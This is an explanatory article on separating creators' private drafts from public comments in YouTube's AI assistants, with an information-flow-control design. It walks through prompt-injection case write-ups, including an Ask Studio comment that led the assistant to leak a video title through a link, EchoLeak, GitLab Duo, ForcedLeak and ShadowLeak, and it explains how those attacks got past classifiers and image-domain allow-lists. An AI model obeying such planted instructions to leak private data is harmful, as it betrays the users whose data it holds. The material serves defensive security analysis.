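# Keeping private creator data apart from public input in AI features for creators and viewers

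## How private drafts and public comments end up in one model input

Video platforms now use large language models, the programs behind chatbots, in two kinds of assistant. A *creator-facing assistant* serves a channel's owner and their team, and can access material they have not published, such as drafts, private videos and audience figures. A *viewer-facing assistant* answers questions from the public or produces output that the public sees. Both take in text that strangers write, which can change what the model does. If a stranger's text and a creator's draft are in the same model input, the stranger may be able to obtain the draft without breaking into any account.

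### What a model reads before it answers

A language model generates each reply from one long input, the *context*, which the platform's software assembles. Suppose a creator asks how viewers received last week's video. The software starts with the developer's standing instructions, which set out the assistant's job and manner, and adds the conversation so far. It then performs *retrieval*, searching a store of documents, here the comments under the video, and copying in the passages that best match the question. Many assistants can also use tools. The model writes a short structured request, such as one for the video's watch-time figures, ordinary code runs it, and the result is added to the context before the model continues. By the end, the context may hold a few hundred words from the developer, a dozen from the creator and several thousand from strangers who commented on the video.

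Model input also accumulates over a conversation. With each new question, chat software usually resends the earlier conversation, often with the documents it fetched along the way. A public comment that came in with the first question can still be in the input at the fourth, when the creator attaches a private draft and asks for notes on the ending. The comment and the draft can therefore end up in the same input without any engineer deciding to combine them.

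The model receives everything in its context as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and computes each next token from the ones before it. Developers label the parts, with markers that show whose turn it is or a heading that introduces the comments, and they train models to give the developer's instructions more weight than anything in a retrieved document. That training helps a good deal, but it only makes the model more likely to follow this priority, and no mechanism in the model enforces it.

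*Prompt injection* exploits this gap. An attacker places text in material that a model will read, so that the model follows the text as an instruction. The name comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form. Programmers have a dependable cure for SQL injection: they send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, and the database never treats the visitor's text as a command. A language model has no separate slot of that kind. In symbols, it draws its answer *y* from a probability distribution

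p(*y* | *i*, *q*, *d*, *c*)

where *i* stands for the developer's instructions, *q* for the creator's question, *d* for the draft and *c* for the comments. All four are on the same side of the bar. Whoever writes *c* has some influence over *y*, and *y* can carry any part of *d*.

### The features in late 2026

Ask Studio is YouTube's chat assistant for creators, built into YouTube Studio, the site and app where they manage their channels. YouTube's (2025) announcement included a sample question about what the community thought of the creator's editing style, which an assistant can hardly answer without reading comments. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *YouTube expands AI-powered creative chatbot to all mobile users* that by mid-November 2026 the company had extended the tool to all mobile users and was promoting its quick summaries of audience sentiment and top comments.

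The same chat box also takes unpublished work. On its help page for Ask Studio, YouTube invites creators to paste in scripts, attach up to ten images, and select draft, private or unlisted videos for suggestions. (Only people the owner invites can watch a private video; anyone with the link can watch an unlisted one.) Creators can also ask about a policy strike or the status of a monetisation appeal, and there is no separate support mode to switch on. YouTube does not explain there how the system divides this work between model calls, so an outsider can't tell from the page whether a draft and a comment ever share a context.

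YouTube assures creators that Ask Studio uses data only from their own channel and audience, and that other creators cannot ask it about their channel. This guards against leaks by restricting who can ask questions, but it doesn't stop a stranger's comment from reaching Ask Studio, because comments are part of the audience data. YouTube also tells creators not to enter confidential information, since human reviewers may read the conversations. That advice is hard to reconcile with the invitation to submit unreleased videos, which are confidential until they come out.

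In late September 2026, YouTube added a draft feedback tool that, according to Begeek's *YouTube Studio* (2026), analyses an unpublished video and suggests changes to its pace, structure or storytelling. A week later, the company's director of news and civics partnerships presented the tool to newsrooms (Feldman, *3 ways YouTube is helping news organizations build for the future*, 2026), whose drafts may include investigations that their subjects don't yet know about. Stout's *Made on YouTube 2026* describes another system, planned for later in the year, that monitors how a thumbnail performs and replaces it with a better one without human involvement. Because thumbnails are public, an automatic swap is a path from analysis inside Studio to something everybody sees.

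According to YouTube's *Creator updates*, suggested replies to comments became available to all creators in November 2025 and imitate the channel's style and tone. A stranger supplies the input, and if the creator accepts the suggestion, the output goes back to the stranger in public. In the same month, YouTube let creators restrict commenting on a video to subscribers, optionally with a minimum subscription time. This reduces the number of strangers who can comment, but a patient attacker can still subscribe and wait.

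On the viewer side, YouTube began testing a conversational search tool called Ask YouTube in April 2026. It reached the mobile app in the United States in October, after the web and television (McNeal, 2026, *YouTube's chat-style search lands on mobile*), and by then it no longer required a Premium subscription (Romero, 2026, *YouTube's contextual AI search rolls out to all users*). Viewers can type any question and ask follow-ups. The answers mix text with clips and, according to YouTube, draw on YouTube content and real-time information from the web. A limited desktop test puts previews of these answers at the top of ordinary search results (Siddiqui, 2026, *YouTube's new search feature takes a page from Google Search*).

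YouTube has also had a tool on its video pages that answers questions about the video being played and, according to YouTube, likewise draws on YouTube and the web. In September Google announced that a new system built on its Gemini models would power Ask YouTube on these pages. *Google To Bring New Video Understanding Tech To Ask YouTube* (Southern, 2026) reports that the system inspects frames, audio and transcripts on demand. Speech in a video, or the words on a sign in the background, can therefore enter a model's context just as typed text can.

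The newest extension, on 30 November, covers select live streams. Oberoi (2026), in *Ask YouTube now lets you catch up on live streams*, relayed the company's explanation that answers depend on where the viewer is in the video and do not cover the full stream. Software can enforce such a limit by leaving the later footage out of the model's context, so that no question can draw out a spoiler. It can also include the footage and instruct the model not to mention it, but a persistent viewer might then get a spoiler anyway. Developers face the same choice with a creator's private drafts, where a leak would matter more.

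Similar pairs of AI features exist outside video. In 2024 Amazon introduced Rufus, which answers shoppers' questions using product listings, customer reviews and the web, and Project Amelia, which answers sellers' questions and can use their own sales figures. Here the private data is sales figures rather than drafts, and the public input is reviews rather than comments.

### Two directions of leak

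A creator who reviews phones might have a draft about a model that the manufacturer has not announced. A developer wants the viewer-facing assistant to answer questions about the channel, and for convenience connects it to the full index of the channel's videos, including drafts, with an instruction not to discuss anything unpublished. A viewer asks what is coming next, and the assistant refuses to answer. The viewer then claims to be the channel's editor, or asks for a quiz on the most recent material, or for a translation of whatever the search returned. The viewer can keep trying without penalty, sees every answer, and needs only one attempt to succeed. Even a refusal can leak information if it confirms that an unpublished video exists.

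Private data can also leak through the creator's own assistant. Suppose a stranger leaves a comment under an old video telling the assistant to put the title of the newest draft into a link to the stranger's website. Later, the creator asks for a summary of the comments. If the assistant can reach drafts and the model follows the comment, the summary includes a link whose address contains the title. When the creator clicks the link, or the app automatically loads an image from that address, the stranger's server records the title. This works even though the stranger has no access to the assistant and the creator does nothing unusual.

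### Three conditions and two forms of one principle

An attacker needs private data within the model's reach, *untrusted input* and an *exit*, all present together. Untrusted input is text, audio or images that someone outside the creator's team could have written or changed. An exit is any route by which information can leave the context and reach someone else, such as a link, an image request, a public reply or a tool call. The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, called much the same combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025.

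Removing any one of the three stops the attack, but not every mishap. If the model reads no untrusted input, it may still put a private detail into a public reply by accident, but a stranger can't deliberately cause it. A hostile comment can still distort the summary the creator reads, even if the model has no way to send data out.

YouTube's features meet the conditions to different degrees. YouTube's public descriptions do not cover the internal design, so some of the entries below are inferences from what each feature does.

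| Feature | Private data | Untrusted input | Possible exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask Studio | Drafts, private videos, analytics, strikes and appeals | Comments | Links or images in an answer, if the app displays them; text that the creator copies into public view |
| Draft feedback | The unpublished video | Any footage or audio from outsiders in the draft | The same as for Ask Studio |
| Suggested replies | Unclear; the feature imitates the channel's style | The comment | The published reply |
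| Ask YouTube | None among the sources that YouTube names | The viewer's question, videos, web pages | The answer itself |

A viewer-facing assistant can't work without two of the conditions, because the viewer's question is untrusted input and the answer on the viewer's screen is an exit. The only condition a designer can remove is private data. A creator-facing assistant is harder to secure because creators want it to read both their drafts and the public comments they receive.

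In its strict form, the design principle that addresses this keeps private data out of any context that public input can reach. Ask Studio could follow it and still summarise comments and give notes on drafts, as long as it used separate contexts and carried no text that strangers had influenced into the context that holds the draft. The strict form does not rely on the model's output being safe, because ordinary code can control what goes into each context, provided that every piece of data has a *label*, a tag that records who may read it and who may have influenced it. However, the strict form rules out some useful requests. A creator may reasonably ask whether the complaints about the last video also apply to the next one, and a single model call cannot answer that without both the comments and the draft in its context.

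The relaxed form lets private data and public input meet on condition that nothing can leave. The system can still answer the creator's question, but its safety depends on a complete list of the ways data can leave, and some are easy to miss. Most engineers would think of the link, but fewer might think of a suggested reply that a busy creator approves at a glance, or a thumbnail that the system picks on its own. Each new feature can add another. Evidence from real leaks, working designs and tests is needed to judge whether the strict form is practical for platforms, and whether the relaxed form holds up against people who look for ways out that its designers missed.

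## Leaks through assistants that read what strangers write

### A comment that reached Ask Studio

In May 2026 a security researcher reported getting data out of a YouTube channel by leaving a comment on it (javoriuski, 2026, *Leaking YouTube Creators Private Videos*). The researcher tested how YouTube's Ask Studio assistant would handle a comment that contained an instruction. After a few attempts, one comment worked. It claimed to come from YouTube's support staff and told the assistant to begin its summary with an official-looking notice. The summary began with that exact notice, and the creator had no way to tell that a commenter had written it.

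Such a comment is hard to catch because a stranger can post a harmless compliment and edit it later. According to javoriuski, YouTube does not notify the creator again after an edit, so a creator who reads every new comment would see only the compliment. The creator also doesn't have to think of asking about comments to set off the attack, because Studio offers ready-made prompts that load them at a click. YouTube lists "Summarize comments" among these prompts on its help page, and on a promotional page it suggests asking for the top five themes or questions in the comments on recent uploads.

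Google rejected the report, so the researcher built a stronger demonstration. The new comment contained instructions for the assistant to add a link to a website the researcher controlled and to put the title of one of the channel's videos in the link's address. When the creator clicked the link, the researcher's server received the title.

The demonstration supports a narrower claim than the post's headline. One video title reached an outside server after one click. The comment contained a request for the title of any video on the channel, and javoriuski doesn't say whether the title that arrived belonged to a private one. javoriuski inferred that private titles were exposed because Ask Studio can see private videos, which is reasonable, since creators can select drafts and private videos for feedback. But Ask Studio may have access to a private video's title only when the creator selects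 that video, and not while it summarises comments. A test using an unselected private video with a distinctive title would have shown whether private titles were exposed.

The leak also exposed a title but no footage. A link's address can hold only a limited amount of text, so it can't contain a video file, but it could include a summary or part of a transcript if the model had either in its context. A title alone can do enough harm. The phone reviewer's draft about an unannounced phone, for example, probably names the phone in its title.

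Google does not appear to have commented publicly on the case since or announced a fix, and the researcher's post is the only source for its replies. In late November 2026 YouTube's help page still offered the comment summary and invited creators to submit private videos, with no warning that comments might contain instructions. The attack may no longer work, because Google could have changed how its servers pass comments to the model, or stopped making links in answers clickable, without telling anyone.

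If the weakness remains, the November extension to all mobile users exposes more people to it. Creators can now also ask for a human support agent in the chat box, although the help page still has an old answer saying the tool won't connect them to support. A false notice about a channel's standing is more believable in a chat that also handles real policy strikes.

### The dispute over what to call it

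According to the researcher, Google replied that the false notice was not a security bug, that it "required social engineering", and that the company would not track it. Google gave the same answer after the researcher showed it the leaked title. Social engineering means deceiving a person into doing something harmful, as when a fake bank email persuades a customer to type in a password. Google's description has some basis, since the title would not have leaked without the creator's click, which the false notice was there to encourage.

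javoriuski answered that social engineering depends on the victim trusting the attacker. Here the creator never sees the stranger's comment and trusts an answer from Google's own product. YouTube has encouraged that trust: its beginner's guide, YouTube's *Ask Studio*, assures creators that their channel data is "private and secure, visible only to you". YouTube's help page does say that the assistant's responses don't reflect YouTube's views and vary in accuracy. But a creator who reads that will expect mistakes about watch time, and has no reason to suspect that a commenter chose the link in the answer.

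Google's rules for bug hunters, outsiders it pays to report flaws, offer a way to test both positions. Google (2023) accepted reports of prompt injections that victims cannot see and that change their accounts or assets, and of injections into tools whose responses feed decisions directly affecting users. It excluded misleading content that people generate in their own sessions. In October 2025 the company moved AI flaws into a separate programme. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025), which announced the change, directed complaints about content to the feedback buttons inside each product, which record details engineers need for a diagnosis, such as the model version.

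Google's new AI bug bounty programme excludes prompt injections as a content issue but accepts attacks that leak sensitive information without the user's approval, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. A prompt injection can therefore qualify if it extracts private data, though getting a model to follow a stranger's instruction earns nothing by itself. Google's examples include an injection that summarises all of someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker, according to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*.

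The false notice is a borderline case under these rules. SecurityWeek describes a phishing provision that covers attackers who persistently inject HTML, the code behind web pages, into Google-branded sites that other people use. The page must lack a warning about user-generated content, and the attack must be convincing. A stored comment persists and reaches another user, and the answer in Studio presented the stranger's words as the assistant's. Google's reviewers would have to decide whether a formatted notice counts as injected HTML.

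The leaked title has a better claim, depending largely on what "approval" means. The creator agreed to open a link, not to send a title to a stranger, and could not have known that the link would do so. If a click counted as approval, every leak through a disguised link would be exempt. Google's general bug-bounty rules, which cover youtube.com, do not treat clicks that way. The February 2025 version, which predates the AI programme, says that bugs needing "exceedingly unlikely" user interaction may not qualify, and gives the example of a victim who must type attack code into Google Maps and then double-click an error message. If the interaction needed is significant but plausible, Google reduces the reward. A creator could plausibly follow a link in an answer from YouTube's own assistant.

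The general rules contain a better argument for Google than the one it reportedly made. Reviewers judge a flaw by the harm that the reporter demonstrated, so if the test extracted only the title of a public video, Google could fairly have asked for evidence of more harm. Even so, the company's threshold for sensitive data looks low. The same rules give the example of a $7,500 reward for a flaw that reveals how many chat messages someone sent in a day.

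Google also had a category for problems that fall between a security hole and a user being fooled. Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define an "abuse risk" as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when used in an unexpected way. The risk often comes with the feature, so the usual response is to add protections and keep the feature running. Comment summaries fit this description well. Google has since moved AI-related abuse into the newer programme. SecurityWeek does not list YouTube among the products in that programme's top two tiers, so Ask Studio would probably fall into the third, where rewards for leaks of sensitive data go up to $10,000.

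Google had used the same label before. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* covers a demonstration by Viktor Markopoulos of the security company FireTail, in which Google's Gemini assistant, asked to summarize an email, read text that was hidden from the recipient. Google called this social engineering and declined to fix it. The label fits one use that TechRadar describes, a fake warning that urges the victim to phone a scammer, because the scam works only if a person believes it. But TechRadar also describes hidden text that makes an AI agent send out the contents of an inbox, which isn't social engineering because no person has to be fooled.

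Google has fixed leaks in its other AI products. In 2024 it fixed one in AI Studio, its site for developers, in which loading an image in the answer sent the data out. The security blog Embrace The Red reported the flaw and noted that an attacker could put the instructions in the frames of a video. Tenable's *The Trifecta* describes three more flaws in the Gemini family that exposed private data and that Google has since fixed. Google may be deciding which leaks to fix based on whether a person has to click, though it hasn't said so publicly.

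Microsoft and Amazon have treated similar weaknesses as flaws to fix. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes how a phishing email made Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, search the victim's inbox and hide what it found in a link. The victim had to click the link, as in Ask Studio, but Microsoft still fixed the flaw in July 2024. Amazon dealt with a similar weakness in Q, its assistant for businesses, by no longer displaying links. On the available evidence, the researcher has the better case about the leaked title, provided that Ask Studio could also have supplied a private one.

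### The same route through office software

The best-documented leak of this kind is EchoLeak, which researchers at Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025. Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching the email and files that the employee is allowed to open. An outsider can't question Copilot but can email the employee. As Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe in *EchoLeak*, the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, and the search brought the outsider's email into the same context as internal documents. Instructions in the email led the model to write the most sensitive details it had into a web address in its answer.

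In an early version, the employee had to click that address, as in Ask Studio. The finished version presented it as the location of an image. The chat window fetched the image automatically, so the data left as soon as the answer appeared. The researchers therefore called the attack "zero-click", although the employee still had to ask Copilot something.

The attack got past several of Microsoft's defences. A classifier, a program trained to recognise injected instructions, missed the email because it read like a normal request to a colleague. A filter removed outside links from answers but missed links written in a less common format. The browser would load images only from approved domains, but one approved Microsoft service could be made to fetch an outside address for the attacker. That last failure matters for any company with hundreds of its own services, because a single insecure service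 can defeat the whole list of approved sites. The email also contained an instruction not to mention it, so the employee saw at most a broken image.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, and Aim published its findings in June. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the United States' National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5 (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026). Microsoft knew of no attack on customers, so EchoLeak was a researchers' demonstration against a live product. Microsoft had fixed the click-dependent Copilot leak a year earlier, and Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, counted a dozen products in which researchers had already found this type of attack. Reddy and Gujral therefore overstate EchoLeak's novelty when they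 call it the first known case of prompt injection extracting data from a production system.

Aim's researchers objected to the faulty filters, but they also thought an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data at all, as quoted in TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. Their position is the strict form of the separation principle, applied to email. Microsoft's changes reportedly included an option to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some settings. Reddy and Gujral acknowledge that Copilot may then miss relevant information from a customer or supplier.

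GitLab, a service where programmers store and discuss source code, resembles YouTube more closely because it hosts public and private projects side by side. Its assistant, Duo, reads code, proposed changes and the comments under them. In May 2025 the company Legit Security showed that a stranger could hide instructions in any of these. When a programmer with access to a private project asked Duo about the public material, Duo copied private code into the address of an image, and the programmer's browser sent the code out when it requested the image. Duo had read only what that programmer was entitled to read. GitLab then stopped Duo's answers from displaying page elements that load content from outside domains. This blocked the method Legit had used, but Duo could still read a stranger's comment and private code in the same context.

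Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, had a similar flaw that Noma Security published in September 2025 under the name ForcedLeak. A stranger could submit text through a public enquiry form, whose description field accepted up to 42,000 characters. When an employee asked Salesforce's Agentforce assistant to deal with the enquiry, the assistant read that text while it also had access to other customers' details. It could then send those details out in the address of an image. Salesforce restricted where images could come from, but its approved list included a domain whose registration had lapsed, and Noma bought that domain for about five dollars. Salesforce recovered the domain and began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its assistants' output.

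Data can leak without appearing on the user's screen. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research, which can read a connected Gmail account and browse the web on its own. The attacker hid instructions in an email for Deep Research to find sensitive messages and visit a web address that included their contents. The request came from the provider's servers, so neither the user's browser nor an employer's monitoring software would necessarily have recorded it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and the provider fixed it in early August. A creator-facing assistant that could open web pages while it had drafts in its context could leak them the same way.

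In each case, the attacker used a channel that exists for strangers, then waited for an authorised person to ask a routine question. Checking that person's permissions could not have helped, because they were allowed to see the data. Most of the known fixes closed an exit after somebody had demonstrated it. EchoLeak and ForcedLeak got past image restrictions that Microsoft and Salesforce already had in place, which counts against the relaxed form of the principle. However, published cases are a skewed sample, because restrictions that hold seldom get written up. These failures show that lists of approved exits can be wrong, but not how often.

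### A claimed leak from a private document

The evidence is much weaker for assistants that the public can question. In August 2026 Klub Kofta Studio, the small developer of the video game *Operation Octo*, said on Reddit that Google's AI-powered search had revealed an unreleased character. eWeek's *Did Google AI Leak Unreleased Game Content From a Private Doc?* (2026) reports that a player had asked about future content and received the name "Vantage Tripod". The developer said the name had never been public, was not yet in the game's data files, and existed only in a private Google Doc. The player had reportedly used a private browsing window, so the search is less likely to have drawn on a signed-in account with access to the document.

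If the claim were true, it would be the simplest form of viewer-facing leak. The player did not plant an instruction or otherwise attack the system. An ordinary question would have been enough to expose the private document because the system had access to it.

Nobody has reproduced the result. The same player could not get the name again, and a technology news site that tried got only material from the public Reddit discussion. When someone asked the system for its source, it answered that it had made the name up. That answer is weak evidence either way, because a language model has no reliable record of where its words came from, and the explanation could itself be made up.

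Google's denial also leaves out retrieval. A spokesperson said the company does not scan private Docs to train general-purpose foundation models such as Gemini. But a system can disclose a document without training on it if it retrieves the document when someone asks a question, as Copilot did in EchoLeak. Google has an opt-in feature that lets its search draw on a user's connected content. eWeek notes that this shows search can use private data in some circumstances, but not that one person's document can surface in a stranger's search.

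More ordinary explanations remain open. The developer may have overlooked a place where the name was public, or may have shared the document through a link that Google's crawler found, since Google says it can index publicly shared Docs whose links are exposed. The model may also have guessed. An exact match looks like strong evidence of a leak, but people report the matches and not the misses. Suppose, purely for illustration, that players ask for spoilers 5,000 times and that each invented name has a one-in-10,000 chance of being right. The chance of at least one match is then

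1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^5,000 ≈ 39%.

The true odds depend on how predictable the game's character names are and on how many people asked, and neither figure is known.

The claim has nevertheless begun to circulate as an established event. An entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *Google AI Allegedly Leaks Private Game Content from Google Docs* (2026), reports the developer's statement as a claim but then explains its classification by saying that someone had used Gemini to extract private information. The summary is marked as AI-generated, and the site warns that its information does not represent the OECD's official views. Better records could have settled whether the claim was true. eWeek advises anyone who sees something similar to save the full question and answer, the citations and the document's access logs, so that an investigator can check whether the system opened the file.

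The table compares the cases by the three conditions for an attack. The *Operation Octo* row gives what the developer alleged.

| Case | Private data | Untrusted input | Exit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask Studio, 2026 | A video title; whether the video was private is unknown | A comment, which its writer can edit later | A link that the creator clicked | Google declined to treat it as a security bug; no announced fix |
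| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 | Email and internal files | An email from outside | An image that loaded automatically | Microsoft fixed it on its servers |
| GitLab Duo, 2025 | Code in private projects | Comments, code and proposed changes | An image that loaded automatically | GitLab blocked page elements that load from outside domains |
| ForcedLeak, Salesforce Agentforce, 2025 | Customers' contact details | A public enquiry form | An image from a lapsed but approved domain | Salesforce recovered the domain and enforced a list of trusted addresses |
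| ShadowLeak, ChatGPT Deep Research, 2025 | Messages in a Gmail inbox | An email from outside | A web request from the provider's servers | The provider fixed it |
| *Operation Octo*, Google search, 2026 | A character's name in a private document (alleged) | A player's ordinary question | The answer itself | Not reproduced; no leak established |

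## Deciding who may read and who may have written each piece of data

An access check protects a draft only until someone opens it. Once a program has copied a paragraph of the draft into a model's context next to a viewer's comment, both are ordinary text, with no labels to show that the paragraph came from an unpublished script and that a stranger wrote the comment.

Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, explained this weakness with an example of three users of a shared computer. Tom lets Dick read a private file but doesn't want Harry to see it. Dick opens the file in a text editor that Harry wrote, and the editor secretly copies the file and gives Harry permission to read the copy. Every access check passes, because the editor runs with Dick's permissions, and Dick may read the original and share any file he creates. An assistant that reads comments is in much the same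 position as Harry's editor, because it runs with the creator's permissions and a stranger may have influenced what it does.

*Information-flow control* is the standard remedy. Ordinary code attaches a label to each piece of data, passes the label on to every copy, and checks it before the data goes anywhere. The first step is to list everything the assistants could draw on, including scripts, titles, transcripts, comments, audience figures, support cases, saved conversations and search indexes.

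### A label with two parts

Each label is a pair, (*R*, *W*), where *R* is the set of people who may read the data and *W* is the set of people who may have written or influenced it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use labels of this kind to restrict what a model can do with its tools. When software combines two pieces of data, the result gets the *join* of their labels:

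(*R*₁, *W*₁) ⊔ (*R*₂, *W*₂) = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *W*₁ ∪ *W*₂)

When two pieces of labeled data are combined, the result keeps only the readers that both labels share, because it may reveal either input. It keeps all the writers from both labels, because anyone who influenced an input may have influenced the result.

Suppose a creator has shared a private video with a sponsor and asks the assistant whether the sponsored segment will pay off. The creator, the editor and the sponsor may all watch the video, but only the creator and the editor may see the channel's revenue. An answer that draws on both may therefore go only to the creator and the editor, even though the sponsor has already seen the video.

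Labels also have an order. One label is higher than another if it allows no additional readers and includes at least the same possible writers:

(*R*₁, *W*₁) ⊑ (*R*₂, *W*₂) when *R*₂ ⊆ *R*₁ and *W*₁ ⊆ *W*₂

Data can safely move up this order, to places with tighter restrictions. At the bottom is public text that only trusted people wrote, such as a product's published instructions. At the top are secrets mixed with text that anyone could have written. This order is a *lattice*, which means, among other things, that any two labels have a single lowest label above them both. That label is their join, and it restricts the result no more than the two inputs require. Joining labels in any sequence gives the same result, so code can label a whole context by adding one document at a time.

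With *n* people there are 2ⁿ possible sets of readers, far too many for a platform with billions of users. In practice, labels name groups, such as "everyone", "paying members" or "this channel's editors". Sandhu describes a military scheme that used only 21 of its 1,024 possible labels. A single channel could probably manage with about a dozen.

### Military origins

The rules for using such labels come from work in the 1970s on military computers that held files at several levels of secrecy. In *Secure Computer Systems*, Bell and LaPadula (1973) set out to define "security" and "compromise" precisely for a whole computer system. In Sandhu's version of their model, a program may read data only at or below its own level and may write only at or above it. A program that can read secret files therefore can't write to an unclassified one.

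The restriction applies to programs and not to people, so an officer with secret clearance can still write an unclassified memo when necessary. The model assumes that the officer won't leak secrets, but it doesn't assume this of the officer's software, which, like Harry's editor, may contain hidden code. To write the memo, the officer logs in at the unclassified level, where the software can't read any secrets. The strict form of the separation principle puts the same restriction on an AI assistant.

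Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, generalised this beyond military ranks. Her model needs only a set of classes, a relation that defines the permitted flows between them, and a rule for combining classes. She showed that these form a lattice under modest assumptions. In one of her examples, a computer holds medical, financial and criminal records. Anything computed from someone's medical and financial records may go only to places cleared for both.

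Biba's model applies the same mathematics to trustworthiness. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) sets out several versions of it, which correspond to choices that the designer of an assistant has to make today:

- Under *strict integrity*, a program may not read anything less trustworthy than itself. An assistant with the power to publish videos could never read a comment.
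- Under the *low-water mark* policy, a program may read anything, but its own trust level drops to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read. An assistant could read comments and would then lose the power to publish.
- Under the *ring* policy, a program may read anything and keep its powers, on the condition that its own checks reliably catch bad input. Nobody can yet give that assurance for a language model.

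The low-water mark fits a chat assistant fairly well, because a conversation starts with trusted instructions and picks up untrusted text as it goes. But MITRE's report warns of its "rather disagreeable behavior", in which a program can lose access to something it needs halfway through a job and can regain it only by restarting. A creator who asked about comments and then wanted to reschedule a video would have to open a new conversation.

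Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, measured how much work such restrictions can prevent. Their system has a model write a complete plan and checks the plan against both parts of the label before running any of it. With the checks on, no attack of the type they tested succeeded, but the share of tasks the system completed in AgentDojo, a standard test for AI agents, fell from 53% to 29%. Most of the loss came from legitimate plans in which untrusted information had to influence a trusted action, as when an agent pays an invoice that arrived from outside. A video platform's losses would depend on how many of its features work like that, such as one that suggests replies to comments and then posts them. Summarising comments doesn't need to trigger any action.

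MITRE's report also describes an audit version of the low-water mark, which records the drop in trust without blocking anything. A platform could run it for a few weeks and count the requests that enforcing the rule would block.

### Two rules and a worked example

Costa and colleagues give two basic rules, which code checks before it carries out a model's request to use a tool:

- **The confidentiality rule.** Data may leave through a channel only if everyone who can read that channel may read the data. If *A* is the channel's audience, the code checks that *A* ⊆ *R*.
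- **The action rule.** A consequential action, such as deleting a video or posting a reply, may go ahead only if everyone who may have influenced it is someone the system trusts for that action. If *T* is the set of trusted people, the code checks that *W* ⊆ *T*.

(Costa and colleagues state the action rule with just two values, trusted and untrusted. Using sets lets a channel trust different people with different actions.)

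Take a public comment and the title of an unreleased video. Everyone may read the comment, and anyone could have written it. Only the creator may read the title, and only the creator wrote it. If both are in one context, anything the model produces from that context gets this label:

({creator}, {creator}) ⊔ (everyone, everyone) = ({creator}, everyone)

Suppose the comment leads the model to put the title into a link to a stranger's website, as in the attack on Ask Studio. The link's audience then includes the stranger, who isn't in {creator}, so the confidentiality rule blocks the link. The code doesn't need to detect that the comment is an attack. The title can still appear as plain text on the creator's screen, because only the creator can read it there.

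The action rule would also block the link if the platform counted adding an outside link as a consequential action, but its main use is against attacks that leak no secrets. For example, a hostile comment might lead the model to try to delete a public video. The confidentiality rule would not apply, so only the action rule would prevent the deletion.

In the opposite case, a creator asks the assistant to email the unreleased title to a sponsor, with no comments in the context. The action rule permits this because only the creator has influenced the request. The confidentiality rule blocks it because the sponsor isn't among the title's readers, even though the creator wants the sponsor to have it. Costa and colleagues note that a system could apply the action rule alone and treat any disclosure in a fully trusted context as intentional. That would be convenient for creators, but it would also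 allow disclosures the model made by mistake. A sensible compromise is to show the creator the exact title and recipient and ask for confirmation.

Both rules are cautious. The model may have ignored the comment, but code can't determine which parts of a context shaped an answer, so it has to treat all of them as if they did. A single comment therefore makes everything that follows untrusted, which is a strong reason to keep comments out of the main context.

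### Labels for one channel

The table applies these labels to a YouTube channel. The reader labels come mostly from YouTube's help pages, including *Change video privacy settings* and *Schedule video publish time*. The writer labels are design judgements.

| Data | Who may read it | Who may have written or influenced it |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The owner and team members whose role covers it | The team, and anyone seen or heard in the footage |
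| Private video | As for a draft, plus people the owner invites | As for a draft |
| Scheduled video | As for a private video until the set time, then everyone | As for a draft |
| Unlisted video | Anyone with the link | As for a draft |
| Members-only video | The team and paying members at the chosen level; everyone may see the title, description and thumbnail | As for a draft |
| Public video | Everyone | As for a draft |
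| Comments | Everyone who can open the video's page | Anyone who can comment there |
| Audience figures | Team members whose role covers them | Viewers, through what they watch and type |
| Revenue | The owner, and team members with a role that includes revenue | YouTube's own systems, and viewers through what they watch and buy |
| Names and email addresses of the team | The owner and managers | The owner and managers |

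Even a creator's own video isn't fully trustworthy by this standard. It may include an interview with a guest, a clip from a fan, or a screenshot of comments, and a model that inspects frames and audio will process all of them. A platform could reasonably trust a video in which the creator talks alone to the camera but distrust one in which the creator reacts to viewers' clips.

Audience figures are also easy to misclassify. A watch-time number can't contain an instruction, but a list of the search terms that brought people to a video can, because strangers typed them.

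Each field in the record of a premiere, a scheduled first showing that viewers watch together, needs its own label. According to YouTube's *Premiere a new video*, the watch page is public before the showing begins, appears in search results, and lets anyone comment. The title is therefore public while the video is still secret. Labeling the whole record "public" would expose the footage and transcript, and labeling it "private" would stop the viewer-facing assistant from mentioning a title that anyone can find by searching. During the showing, the footage itself needs more than one label, because viewers can rewind but can't skip ahead of what has played, so each minute becomes public as it airs.

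Unlisted videos are hard to label because nobody has a list of who can read them. YouTube's *Older unlisted content* reminds creators that such videos "are not Private", and anyone who has the link can share it. If someone adds an unlisted video to a public playlist, it can also appear in search results. But labelling an unlisted video "everyone" would allow an assistant to recommend it to people who would never otherwise have found it. To be cautious, an assistant should treat the video as private when taking information from it, unless the viewer is asking from that video's own page and so already has the link. When adding information to the video, such as a description, the assistant should assume that anybody might read it.

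According to YouTube's *Live stream to members-only*, non-members can still see the title, description and thumbnail of members-only material. Who may read the rest changes whenever somebody joins or cancels, so the label should name the membership level, and the code should look up its current members when a question arrives. Since anyone can buy a membership, this label protects paid content, but a creator shouldn't rely on it to keep a secret.

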